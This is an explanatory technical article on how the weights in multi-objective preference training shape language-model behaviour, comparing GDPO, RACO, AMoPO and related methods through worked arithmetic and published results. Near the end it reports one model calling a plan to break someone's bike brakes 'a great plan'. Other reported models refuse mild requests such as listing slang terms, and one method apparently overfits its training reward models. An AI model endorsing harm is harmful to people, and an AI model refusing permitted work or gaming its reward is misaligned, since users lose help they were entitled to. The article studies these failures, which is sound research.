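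Even on the quarter circle, equal steps in the weights produce unequal steps in the outcome. Going from 100:0 to 90:10 moves the outcome 6 degrees along the circle, while going from 60:40 to 50:50 moves it 11. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains geometrically why evenly spaced weights do not produce evenly spaced points. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives an engineering example, a cantilever beam designed at 100 evenly spaced weights. The designs clustered on some parts of the front and left wide gaps on others, partly because a weighted sum selects points by the slope of the front and so oversamples sharp bends.

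The KL penalty makes the jumps more gradual. Suppose a policy can write only two summaries, one with all the quality and one with all the conciseness, and the reference model writes each half the time. Mixing the two gives a straight front. The exact solution writes the high-quality summary with probability $\sigma\big((w_q - w_c)/\beta\big)$. At $\beta = 1$, quality-to-conciseness weights of 60:40, 80:20 and 90:10 give probabilities of 55%, 65% and 69%, so behaviour changes gradually and only a little. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same weights give 88%, 99.8% and 99.97%, which is close to a switch. At a $\beta$ of about 0.43, weights of 80:20 give exactly 80%, but only because of this particular combination of penalty and reference model.

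So a jump, a flat stretch or an uneven curve can all come from training that worked perfectly. Two things cannot. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$ on goal $i$, let policy $A$ be the best one for weights $w$, and let $B$ be the best one for weights $w'$. By definition, $A$ scores at least as well as $B$ under $w$, and $B$ at least as well as $A$ under $w'$. Adding the two inequalities gives

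$$\sum_i (w_i - w_i')\,\big(J_i(A) - J_i(B)\big) \ge 0$$

The KL penalties cancel in the addition. If two policies differ in only one weight, the policy with the higher weight must do at least as well on that goal, whatever the shape of the front. A model should also score at least as high on its own weighted sum as any model trained on other weights.

### A length limit that hardly responded to its weight

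*GDPO* directly tests whether behaviour follows the weights. It trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on 40,000 competition mathematics problems with two rewards. One was 1 for a correct final answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The weight on correctness stayed at 1 while the weight on length took four values. Both rewards are simple rules, so the test used no learned reward model. The KL penalty was very weak.

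The table shows the share of responses over the length limit on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems that each model answered 16 times. Before training, 85.6% of responses exceeded the limit. The last two columns show results for a modified reward, explained below.

| Length weight | Correctness to length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, modified reward | GDPO, modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50:50 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
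| 0.75 | 57:43 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 67:33 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 80:20 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

Under GRPO, halving the length weight changed the outcome by about one response in 480. Only cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then more than 95% of responses stayed within the limit. *GDPO* attributes this to the length goal being much easier to meet than the correctness goal. In a similar run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward was nearly perfect within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped and then had to recover.

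The exchange rate offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a long response to some problem is correct with probability $p_L$ and a short one with probability $p_S$. With a length weight of $w$, the weighted sum favours the long response only if

$$p_L - p_S > w$$

At a weight of 1 this never happens. At 0.5, the extra length has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 by more than 25. Across AIME, the models trained with GRPO lost only 2 to 5 points of accuracy compared with the untrained model, so the extra length probably exceeded those thresholds on few problems. A faithful optimiser of these weights would therefore also show a roughly flat response. The user who expected 80 to 20 to loosen the limit substantially had misjudged how much accuracy was lost by keeping to it.

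Accuracy did move in the intended direction, though response length alone would not have shown it. As the length weight fell from 1.0 to 0.25, GRPO's accuracy on AIME rose at every step, from 50.2% to 53.3%. That gain is about 15 responses out of 480 and is reported without error bars. The average over all five benchmarks rose by only half a point.

GDPO's lower rates of overlong responses fit the earlier calculation for pass-or-fail rewards, in which rare violations count for more.

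### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The modified reward pays for length only if the answer is also correct. A correct short response then earns $1 + w$, a correct long one earns 1, and a wrong one earns nothing. The long response is now the better choice if

$$\frac{p_L}{p_S} > 1 + w$$

If the model solves a hard problem 20% of the time within the limit and 32% of the time beyond it, the 12-point gain is too small under the original reward to justify the length at any of the four weights. Under the modified reward, the ratio of the two rates is 1.6, so the long response scores higher at weights of 0.25 and 0.5 and lower at 0.75 and 1.0. The weight now determines which response scores higher on many ordinary problems, and the last two columns of the table show a much larger change in behaviour as the weight varies.

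Behaviour follows the weight in an orderly but still uneven way. With GDPO, the first cut in the length weight raised the share of overlong responses on AIME from 12.3% to 31.9%, and two more cuts added less than one percentage point. At a length weight of 0.25, replacing the original reward with the modified one raised GDPO's average accuracy over the five benchmarks from 69.3% to 71.2%, but it also raised the average share of overlong responses from 1.6% to 13.8%.

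By the stated weights, however, that trade lowers the average score. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a response within the limit as 0.25, the model trained on the original reward averages 0.939 and the model trained on the modified one averages 0.928. The modified reward made behaviour respond to the weight by replacing the weighted sum with a bonus that multiplies correctness instead of adding to it. Many users would prefer the result because a short wrong answer is worth little to them, but for those users the original sum did not express what they wanted.

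In its general form, the method gives the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. The threshold is obvious when the harder reward is a rule for correctness, but setting one for a learned quality score would bring back the problem of offsets.

### Format and correctness in tool calling

Another experiment in *GDPO* weighted two rewards equally but gave them different ranges. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Each result is an average over five runs on a standard tool-calling benchmark.

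| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. A reward whose range is six times as wide can easily outweigh the other, as the proofs about variance predict. The model did learn the format under plain GRPO, which adds the same two rewards in the same proportions but keeps the division. One likely reason is that the division enlarges the update in groups where every call is equally wrong and only the format varies. The division can cancel a user's weights, but here it probably helped. GDPO improved on GRPO by 2.6 points of accuracy and 4.3 points of format. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains shrank to 1.7 and 0.6.

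The programming tasks added a third reward for code that ran without errors. Adding this reward mattered more than the choice between GRPO and GDPO. On one benchmark, it cut the share of faulty programs from 14.1% to 3.9% under GRPO and from 13.2% to 2.5% under GDPO, while the pass rate stayed near 65%. Adding a reward also had a far larger effect here than small changes to a reward's weight had in the length experiment.

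### More weight on syntax, worse syntax

A striking failure in this literature comes from *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026), which trained models to turn a written description of a business process into a diagram in a standard notation. An automated framework scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on three goals. Syntax covered 16 rules, such as giving every branching point a matching join, readability covered 15 measures of complexity, and faithfulness covered seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram. Invalid outputs received −1. The training algorithm normalises the total reward within a group of four outputs, as GRPO does.

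After an initial round of imitation learning, Llama 3.1 8B trained with equal weights scored 0.926 on syntax. With 60% of the weight on syntax and 20% each on readability and faithfulness, it scored 0.662. Emphasising readability lowered the readability score from 0.934 to 0.813, and emphasising faithfulness lowered the faithfulness score from 0.594 to 0.564.

Comparing the models by each one's own weights shows that no shape of the front can explain this. The table applies the weights used in training to the average scores that Rombach and colleagues report for valid diagrams.

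| Model and emphasis | Score of the model trained on these weights | Score of the equal-weight model on the same weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, syntax | 0.684 | 0.861 |
| Llama, readability | 0.781 | 0.864 |
| Llama, faithfulness | 0.663 | 0.728 |
| Qwen, syntax | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Qwen, readability | 0.848 | 0.845 |
| Qwen, faithfulness | 0.684 | 0.702 |

All three Llama models score lower than the equal-weight model on the sum they were trained to maximise. Counting invalid outputs would widen the gap for syntax, because the syntax-weighted model produced 82 valid diagrams out of 105 and the equal-weight model produced 102. Training the same starting model could produce a much better policy, but these runs did not. Qwen 2.5 14B behaved more normally. Its syntax score did not change significantly when syntax got more weight. When readability got more weight, its readability score rose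 from 0.923 to 0.946 and its syntax score fell.

Rombach and colleagues call the Llama result policy collapse, meaning that the model settled on one narrow kind of poor output. They offer two reasons for it. When one goal has most of the weight, the comparison between the four outputs depends mainly on that goal, and if the outputs hardly differ on it, the training signal is mostly noise. They also argue that, because the three goals are properties of the same diagram, optimising for one disrupts the structure that all three need.

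The first reason is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. The other goals kept 40% of the weight, so if syntax hardly varied within a group, those goals would have accounted for most of the differences between outputs. The second reason is plausible but would also apply to Qwen.

Chance may account for a good part of the effect, because the study trained each configuration only once. When it repeated the equal-weights run with separate code that computes the same reward, the Llama model scored 0.869 on syntax instead of 0.926. Without the initial imitation learning, the score with equal weights fell to 0.664, almost exactly the level of the syntax-weighted model. Emphasising syntax, also without imitation learning, gave a higher score of 0.769, though on only 26 valid diagrams.

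The advice to use equal weights by default therefore rests on one model and one starting point. The experiment does show that changing the weights can make an unstable training run fail, even with fully automatic scores and no learned reward model.

### When the goals agree, or seem to

Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) used learned rewards in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, where they trained families of models with MODPO. They used preference pairs to train for helpfulness and a reward model to train for a second goal. The weight on helpfulness usually ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 or 0.9. Before training, they measured how often the better answer in a pair for one goal was the worse answer for the other, and how strongly scores on the two goals correlated across the reference model's answers.

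On HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, these measurements predicted the results fairly well. Helpfulness and correctness disagreed on only 2.7% of pairs, and both improved at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity disagreed on 77.4%, and raising the weight on helpfulness produced a clean shift from short answers to helpful ones. A weight can't do much when the goals nearly coincide, so if a user changes it and sees little effect, that doesn't necessarily indicate a fault.

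On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, the same measurements failed. Helpfulness disagreed with honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following on fewer than 20% of pairs, yet every trained model scored worse than the reference on the second goal, even when that goal had 90% of the weight. The models had become long-winded and repetitive, and some averaged about 970 words per answer.

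Tsoi and Dönmez then generated new answers from the same models with a penalty on repetition. Average answer length fell by 59%, and the scores on both goals rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The same change hardly affected the HelpSteer models' scores. The apparent conflict on UltraFeedback came at least partly from how the models produced text. However, the reward model may penalise repetition too heavily, and the experiment can't separate that from a real improvement in the answers.

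On a third dataset, average helpfulness rose and average harmlessness fell as the weight on helpfulness increased. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that changing the weight does change behaviour but does not guarantee a particular result, because its effect depends on the training data and the settings used to generate answers. They trained one model per setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

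### One model for every weighting

Training a separate model for each setting of the weights takes a lot of computing time. In one comparison by Lee and colleagues, eleven such models took 102 GPU hours, while a single model that receives the weights in its prompt took 9. Changing those weights changed the single model's answer to a question about which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. At 50 to 50, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

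Lee and colleagues add a second player to the training process to prevent the collapse that a poor choice of training weights can cause. This player controls the distribution of training weights and shifts it towards weightings where the current policy gets a low weighted return. It uses each score's rank within a batch, so that a reward with large values does not dominate this choice. But the policy still trains on the raw weighted sum, so differences in scale between the reward models still change the effective weights.

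He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also put the weights in the prompt but give them a second meaning. Their objective, in simplified form, is

$$c_1 \sum_i w_i J_i \;-\; c_2 \max\Big(0,\ \mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}],\, \mathbf{w}\big) - \phi\Big)$$

where the MSE is the mean squared difference between the policy's average rewards and the weights, $\phi$ is a tolerance, and training adjusts $c_1$ and $c_2$ as it goes. The first part is the usual weighted sum. The second part treats the weights as targets, so that weights of 80 to 20 call for average rewards near 0.8 and 0.2.

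A toy task shows the difference between the two meanings. A simulated fisherman can either fish or gather wood. Ordinary training on the weighted sum, at nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9, produced outcomes dominated by one activity. According to He and colleagues, this is a failure to follow the weights. Their own method produced mixtures close to the requested proportions. But the fisherman can't gather wood while fishing, so the front should be nearly straight, and on a straight front the weighted sum is highest at a corner, where he does only one activity. Their method does better only if the user meant the weights as proportions.

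Users may well mean a weight as a target level. But with learned reward models, a target level is even less well defined than an exchange rate, because the models' arbitrary offsets cancel in a weighted sum but not in a target. The target term also pushes a reward down when it exceeds its weight, even if the extra helpfulness does not reduce harmlessness.

### Order, coverage and emphasis

Studies of weight-conditioned models often test whether outcomes follow the order of the weights. He et al. rank the outcomes by the direction of the reward vector and use Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with the ranking of the weights. Tau is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Their model scored 1.00 both for humour against helpfulness and for harmlessness against helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context, a method that writes target reward values into the prompt, scored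 0.78 and 0.91. With eleven weight settings, 0.78 means that 6 of the 55 pairs were in the wrong order.

Models trained separately on the plain weighted sum also scored 1.00 on Kendall's tau, though on only five weights. So outcomes can follow the order of the weights perfectly even with learned rewards and linear scalarisation. But Kendall's tau cannot detect an error of scale, because stretching the scores doesn't change the order of the outcomes.

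Coverage of the front is a separate matter, usually measured by hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that at least one model in the set matches or beats on every goal. For example, three models with quality and conciseness levels of (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) cover an area of 6 measured from zero. For humour and helpfulness, He and colleagues report a hypervolume of 14.2 for their set, compared with 6.8 for the separately trained models. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the figures are 10.2 and 9.0. The comparison somewhat favours their set because it had eleven points, while the separately trained set had five.

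Hypervolume does not depend on which preference weights led to which outcome. If the three models above swapped their preference weights, so that a request for quality returned the shortest summary, the area would still be 6. Hypervolume is higher when the models offer a wide range of good outcomes, but a user who asks for a particular mixture also needs the outcome to match that request.

Lee and colleagues add measures that do use the requested weights. One is the model's return, weighted as its prompt requests, and two others describe how well the model performs on its worst weighting. These measures can reveal that a model ignores the requested weights, but only if some other policy does better at the same weights. They still depend on the units of the reward models.

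The closest thing to a test of whether achieved emphasis matches requested emphasis comes from work without reward training. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) changed a model's answers by adding vectors to its internal activations, one for each of four values such as social justice or accuracy. Judges then compared each steered answer with an unsteered one. The net steering effect is the share of comparisons in which the steered answer put more emphasis on the requested value, minus the average share for the unrequested values.

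On questions about climate policy, plain steering won 55.2% of comparisons on the requested value and 49.4% on the other values, a net effect of 5.9 points when calculated from unrounded figures. The steering vectors overlap, which distorts the weights before the model generates any text. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.7, adding them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 moves the activations by 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.94 along the first direction and by 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.76 along the second. This turns the requested 80 to 20 split into about 55 to 45.

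Pan and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weights by the inverse of the matrix of overlaps, which restores 0.8 and 0.2 exactly. The net effect rose to 14.0 points. Most of the gain came from a drop in spillover to 42.9%, while the effect on the requested value rose only to 56.8%. So exact control over the activations still produced only modest control over the text. The measure also covers requests for only one value at a time, so it does not test whether a request for 80 to 20 differs in the right way from one for 60 to 40.

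Whatever the measure, results depend on which reward models score the answers. Lee and colleagues rescored the answers each method had generated for harmlessness against helpfulness, using reward models not used in training. Their own method stayed ahead. The front of Rewards-in-Context collapsed, although it had looked good under the original reward models, which suggests that the method had fitted those models instead of the goals behind them. Rescoring with new reward models can reveal that kind of failure, but their scales are also arbitrary, so it cannot show whether a model given weights of 80 to 20 applied the exchange rate its user intended.

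## Comparisons of methods that train without reward models

Learned reward models give scores in arbitrary units, so a developer who wants to keep the user's weights intact might drop the scores and train directly on the preference pairs. DPO loss weighting takes this approach, so the scale of a reward model's scores can no longer distort the weights. But the weights mean something different in this method, because they multiply each goal's loss instead of its reward.

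### Weighted losses count votes

Take two answers to one prompt, and let $\Delta_i$ be the first answer's lead over the second on goal $i$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share $\sigma(\Delta_i)$ of judges prefers the first answer on that goal. Write $h$ for $\beta$ times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the first answer over the second. With many judgements of this pair, the weighted loss is

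$$-\sum_i w_i\Big[\sigma(\Delta_i)\log\sigma(h) + \big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)\log\big(1-\sigma(h)\big)\Big]$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma(h) = \sum_i w_i\,\sigma(\Delta_i)$$

Training on the weighted sum of rewards instead gives $h = \sum_i w_i \Delta_i$, a weighted average of the reward differences $\Delta_i$, whereas weighting the losses averages the shares of judges who prefer one response over the other.

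Weighting rewards and weighting losses can favour different answers. Suppose the first answer leads by 4 on one goal and trails by 1 on the other, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The weighted reward difference is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.5, which favours the first answer. These differences mean that 98% of judges prefer the first answer on the first goal and 27% on the second. The weighted loss is therefore lowest when the preference probability for the first answer is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.48, which favours the second. At $\beta = 0.1$, weighting rewards multiplies the odds of the first answer by about 150, while weighting losses roughly halves them.

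The table varies only the first lead. The last two columns give $\sigma(h)$, and a value above 0.5 means training favours the first answer.

| Lead on the first goal | Weighted reward | $\sigma(h)$, weighted rewards | $\sigma(h)$, weighted losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 4 | +0.5 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 10 | +2.3 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

Under weighted losses, the first goal can contribute at most 0.3 to the total, however large the lead on that goal. The second goal contributes 0.19, so the total stays below 0.5.

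Weighted losses fix the length rule's share of the votes at 20%, so the summariser is not exposed to the ever-wider score gaps that the rule can produce in a reward model. If 70% of annotators prefer the longer summary on quality, the target for that summary is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and training slightly favours it.

Disagreement among annotators still affects the result. If only 60% prefer the longer summary on quality, the target falls to 0.48 and training favours the shorter one, even though quality has 80% of the weight. The switch happens at 62.5% agreement. A developer who hires less consistent annotators would therefore get shorter summaries from the same weights.

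With more than two answers, the choice of pairs also matters. If a third answer trails the second by 4 on the first goal and leads it by 1 on the other, the weighted loss gives target log-odds of −0.07 between the first and second answers, −0.07 between the second and third, and −0.48 between the first and third. Log-odds from a single policy must add up, so the first two targets would require −0.14 between the first and third answers. Training therefore produces a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. Weighted rewards have no such conflict, because the leads themselves add up.

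### Which trade-off a user is likely to mean

Counting votes makes sense when the weights represent shares of people. A team might choose weights of 80 to 20 because four fifths of its customers care mainly about quality, and it may not want one group to win by having more extreme scores. Counting votes also makes sense for a developer who trusts the direction of each comparison but not the size of the gap in scores.

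A user who asks for 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness is more likely to care about the size of the differences between answers. Suppose 65% of judges find one answer more helpful, but every judge finds it more dangerous. Weighting the losses gives that answer a target preference probability of 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.52, so it is favoured however dangerous it is. Under weighted rewards, a harmlessness gap of 2.5, which corresponds to 92% agreement, is enough to reverse the ranking. Bradley–Terry gaps are an imperfect measure of danger because they reflect how reliably judges agree, but they keep growing as agreement approaches 100%.

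Weighting rewards seems closer to what most people mean when they assign weights to two qualities of an answer. Switching to weighted losses to avoid distorting those weights can therefore distort them in a different way.

A developer can weight rewards without training reward models. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) describes a method that trains one DPO policy per goal, raises each policy's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. In the example above, the separate policies would learn leads of 4 and −1, and the product would again favour the first answer by 0.5. The method therefore brings back the exchange rate between goals and the scale factors that come from labeller noise.

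### How RACO corrects a weighted update

Chen and colleagues' method, RACO (reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives), starts from the weighted sum of DPO losses and changes the direction of each training step. They worry that a weighted step can make one goal worse when another direction would have improved both.

RACO adapts CAGrad, the algorithm from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021). A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so training moves the opposite way. CAGrad moves against the average of the tasks' gradients, with a correction that helps whichever task is improving least. For goals with gradients $g_i$, each RACO step has four parts.

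1. Compute the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$. Plain loss weighting would follow this and stop here.
2. Find correction coefficients $p_i$, which are non-negative and sum to one, by minimising $G_p^\top g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$, where $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the correction.
3. Clip each coefficient at the user's weight: $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$.
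4. Form the clipped mixture $\tilde G_p = \sum_i \tilde p_i g_i$, rescale it to length $c\,\|g_0\|$ and add it to the weighted gradient:

$$G_0 = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G_p}{\|\tilde G_p\|}$$

With two goals, the second part has a closed-form solution, so it adds little computation.

Suppose the gradients for quality and conciseness both have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and $c = 0.4$. A plain weighted step lowers the quality loss at a rate of 0.70 but raises the conciseness loss at a rate of 0.20. The correction puts all its weight on conciseness, so the corrected step lowers both losses, at rates of 0.56 and 0.09, which is the joint improvement Chen and colleagues want.

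The corrected step is the same as a plain step with weights of 0.80 and 0.49, or about 62 to 38. Progress measured by the weights the user set falls from 0.52 to 0.46. If the user wanted 80 to 20, the plain step was better at that moment.

### Clipping before rescaling

Chen and colleagues added the clipping because CAGrad can over-correct. They attribute this to noisy gradients in a model with billions of parameters, and to uneven user weights, which leave one goal far behind and so shift the correction towards it. They write that clipping does not "upweight any objective beyond its assigned importance".

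That is true of the clipped coefficients, but the step then rescales them. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7, clipping gives 0.3 and 0.2. Rescaling changes the length of the mixture but keeps its proportions, so the correction is split 60 to 40. Conciseness gets 40%, which is twice its stated share but less than the 70% it would have had without clipping.

In the example with gradients 120 degrees apart, clipping does not change the final correction, because it cuts the coefficient on conciseness from 1 to 0.2 and rescaling then reverses the cut. The other coefficient is zero, and Chen and colleagues' proof includes this among the cases where the clipped and unclipped directions are the same.

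### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues say that RACO converges to points that respect the user's weights. Their theorem concerns the weighted loss $\mathcal{L}_w = \sum_i w_i \mathcal{L}_i$. Let $L_0$ be its value before training. If the gradients change smoothly and the step size $\eta$ is small enough, then at some point in the first $T$ steps the squared length of the weighted gradient is no larger than

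$$\frac{2}{1-c^2}\cdot\frac{L_0}{\eta T}$$

This bound shrinks towards zero as training continues. Any limit point of training is a critical point of the weighted loss, where the gradient of that loss is zero. Every such point is also Pareto-critical, which means that no direction of change in the parameters lowers all the losses to first order.

DPO loss weighting descends the same $\mathcal{L}_w$ as RACO, and setting $c = 0$ in the theorem gives its guarantee. In this sense, the baseline follows the weights as well as RACO does. Its guarantee is stronger, because the bound grows with $c$ and is 2.8 times as large at $c = 0.8$ as at $c = 0$.

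The theorem also doesn't depend on the clipping rule. The proof requires only that the correction is never longer than $c\,\|g_0\|$, so it would hold for a correction in a random direction or one that always favoured conciseness. The correction shrinks with the weighted gradient and disappears at a critical point, so RACO and plain weighting can end in different places only if training stops early or the loss has several critical points. Both are likely with language models, but the theorem gives no reason to expect RACO's end point to be closer to the user's wishes.

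A second theorem shows that, for two goals, clipping the correction, as RACO does, guarantees at least as large a fall in the weighted loss per step as leaving it unclipped, as CAGrad does. The theorem does not compare RACO with plain weighting.

Chen and colleagues give a small worked example on which all three methods can be compared. It has two prompts with two answers each, and the two goals, weighted 5% and 95%, favor different answers on both prompts. The best possible policy can be calculated exactly, because it should choose the answer favored by the second goal 95% of the time. The table shows the methods' losses after 100 steps, and the last column converts these losses into the weights that would have produced them.

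| Method | Loss on goal 1 | Loss on goal 2 | Weighted loss | Acts like weights of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 6:94 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 17:83 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 11:89 |
| Exact optimum | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5:95 |

Clipping removes about half of CAGrad's departure from the stated weights, but plain weighting follows them most closely. However, RACO had the lowest weighted loss after the first step, at 0.39 compared with 0.42 for plain weighting. Its correction pointed in almost the same direction as the weighted gradient, which made the step longer.

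Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the theory. The theorem does not imply global Pareto optimality. The proof assumes exact gradients, but real training estimates them from small batches, and an analysis of that case would have to account for how noise affects the clipping. They also do not show how many preference pairs a developer needs to recover the trade-off that a whole population of users would want.

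### AMoPO, the other baseline

Chen and colleagues compare RACO with DPO loss weighting and with a method that Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, designed to need neither reward models nor a reference model. AMoPO scores an answer by the average log-probability that the policy gives its words. For each goal $k$, it rewrites the prompt into a version $x_k^*$ that names the goal and states the answer's score on it. The loss is

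$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \alpha_k \log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi(y^+ \mid x_k^*) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi(y^- \mid x_k^*)\right)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of words or word parts in an answer.

This formula uses the same preferred answer for every goal and changes only the prompt, so it doesn't fit a pair in which the longer summary is better on quality and the shorter one is better on conciseness. Liu and colleagues trained on helpfulness, correctness and instruction following, which rarely conflict strongly.

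The user doesn't set the weights $\alpha_k$ either. For each goal, AMoPO takes the mean and variance of the probabilities that the model gives to the words of the answers, and draws a random number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. It then converts the draws into weights that sum to one, which shrinks the differences between them. For example, draws of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for three goals would give weights of 37%, 33% and 30%. The method therefore weights the goals roughly equally, with random variation.

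Liu and colleagues compared this scheme with fixed equal weights. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, the scheme raised the win rate from 57.6% to 58.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 65.3% to 69.3% for a 32-billion-parameter one. On Arena-Hard, a harder test of the same kind, it lowered the smaller model's win rate from 65.2% to 64.4% and raised the larger model's from 88.4% to 92.0%. The scheme may be useful for improving overall quality, but it doesn't take a user's preferences as input.

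Liu and colleagues describe AMoPO's weighting step as interchangeable, so a developer can replace the random weights with a user's. Chen and colleagues list AMoPO as accepting user weights and ran it at the same settings as RACO. They therefore tested a different use of the method from the one Liu and colleagues evaluated.

### Summaries: where the gains came from

For the summariser's two goals, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B at five weights on quality: 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. They set aside 2,000 pairs for validation. For each goal they computed a margin, the average of

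$$\sigma\big(\log\pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log\pi(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the summary that wins on that goal. RACO's front lay outside those of both baselines on both models. At uneven weights, the baselines generally improved the favoured goal at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. On Llama with 80% of the weight on quality, it was the only method that also improved conciseness.

If one method beats another on both goals, the user's weights no longer matter to the comparison, so these results are the best evidence for RACO. The definition of the margin shows where the gains came from. On each of the 60% of training pairs where the goals conflict, the two margins always add up to exactly 1, so a gain on one goal is an equal loss on the other. If the validation pairs have the same mix, and $a$ is the average margin on pairs where the goals agree, then

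$$m_{\text{qual}} + m_{\text{conc}} = 0.6 + 0.8\,a$$

Improving both margins therefore requires a higher $a$. RACO's advantage on this measure must come from the 40% of pairs in which the goals do not conflict.

A correction step that uses a more even mixture would shift training towards pairs where the two goals agree. At the start of training, a pair where they conflict pulls the policy in opposite directions, so part of its influence cancels. It has 60% of the influence of an agreeing pair when the mixture is 80 to 20, but only 20% when the mixture is 60 to 40. This shift may be a sensible way to train, but it doesn't settle the conflicts according to the user's weights.

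The margin also measures the probability the model assigns to other people's summaries, rather than the summaries it generates. In a second experiment, which traded quality against faithfulness to the source, two learned judge models scored generated summaries of 2,000 Reddit posts. RACO again had the better front on both language models, most clearly at weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Although RACO trains without reward models, the scores in this experiment come from them, and Tsoi and Dönmez found that the length and repetitiveness of answers can confound such scores.

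Chen and colleagues tested the clipping by training with and without it. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the unclipped method gave a large coefficient to the less important goal. Clipping improved the validation margins on both goals at these weights, even though rescaling partly undoes the clipping. The benefit was greatest at the most uneven weights and small at equal weights, where clipping rarely applies.

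The constant $c$ also changes the outcome. Raising it from 0.35 to 0.45 modestly improved quality and made summaries longer. Chen and colleagues chose 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models, 0.7 for the Gemma instruction-tuned model and 0.8 for base models. Two developers who set the same weights but different values of $c$ could therefore get different trade-offs, as they could with different KL strengths.

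### Safety: a pull towards the middle

Chen and colleagues ran the safety experiments on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, using the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. They first trained the base models to answer questions, using a supervised dataset. They then scored the answers on both goals with public reward models and found that RACO gave better trade-offs across all four models.

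GPT-5.1 also compared RACO's answers with those of each baseline. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons. With equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%. With 80% on harmlessness, the results were more mixed, and RACO won only 43% in one case and 46% in another.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the judge's instructions, which put harmlessness first regardless of the weights the model was trained on. At high weights on harmlessness, RACO's answers were slightly less harmless than the baselines' but much more helpful. The same instructions make the high win rates hard to interpret, because a model that favours harmlessness will do well with this judge even when the user puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness.

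Two of the published examples show both sides of this, with answers from models trained with 80% of the weight on helpfulness. In one, a user planned to break an annoying man's bike brakes. AMoPO's model called this a great plan, while RACO's told the user not to do it and suggested talking to the man or reporting him. RACO's answer is better under almost any weights. In the other, a user asked for slang terms used to describe adult films. RACO's model declined to list them and instead offered a discussion of how film scholars write about the genre. Chen and colleagues count this as preserving harmlessness, but a user who had asked for mostly helpful answers might think it failed to follow the weights.

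RACO thus gave the less favoured goal more than the baselines did, whether the high weight was on helpfulness or harmlessness. The corrected steps in the earlier calculations do the same. The weights still affected the responses. When asked for a sexually explicit scene, the Qwen model trained with 80% of the weight on harmlessness refused in one sentence, while the one trained with equal weights refused but offered to write a romantic scene instead. On a harmless question about accidentally kicking a classmate, both models gave similar advice in slightly different tones.

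### Evidence from comparisons that include reward models

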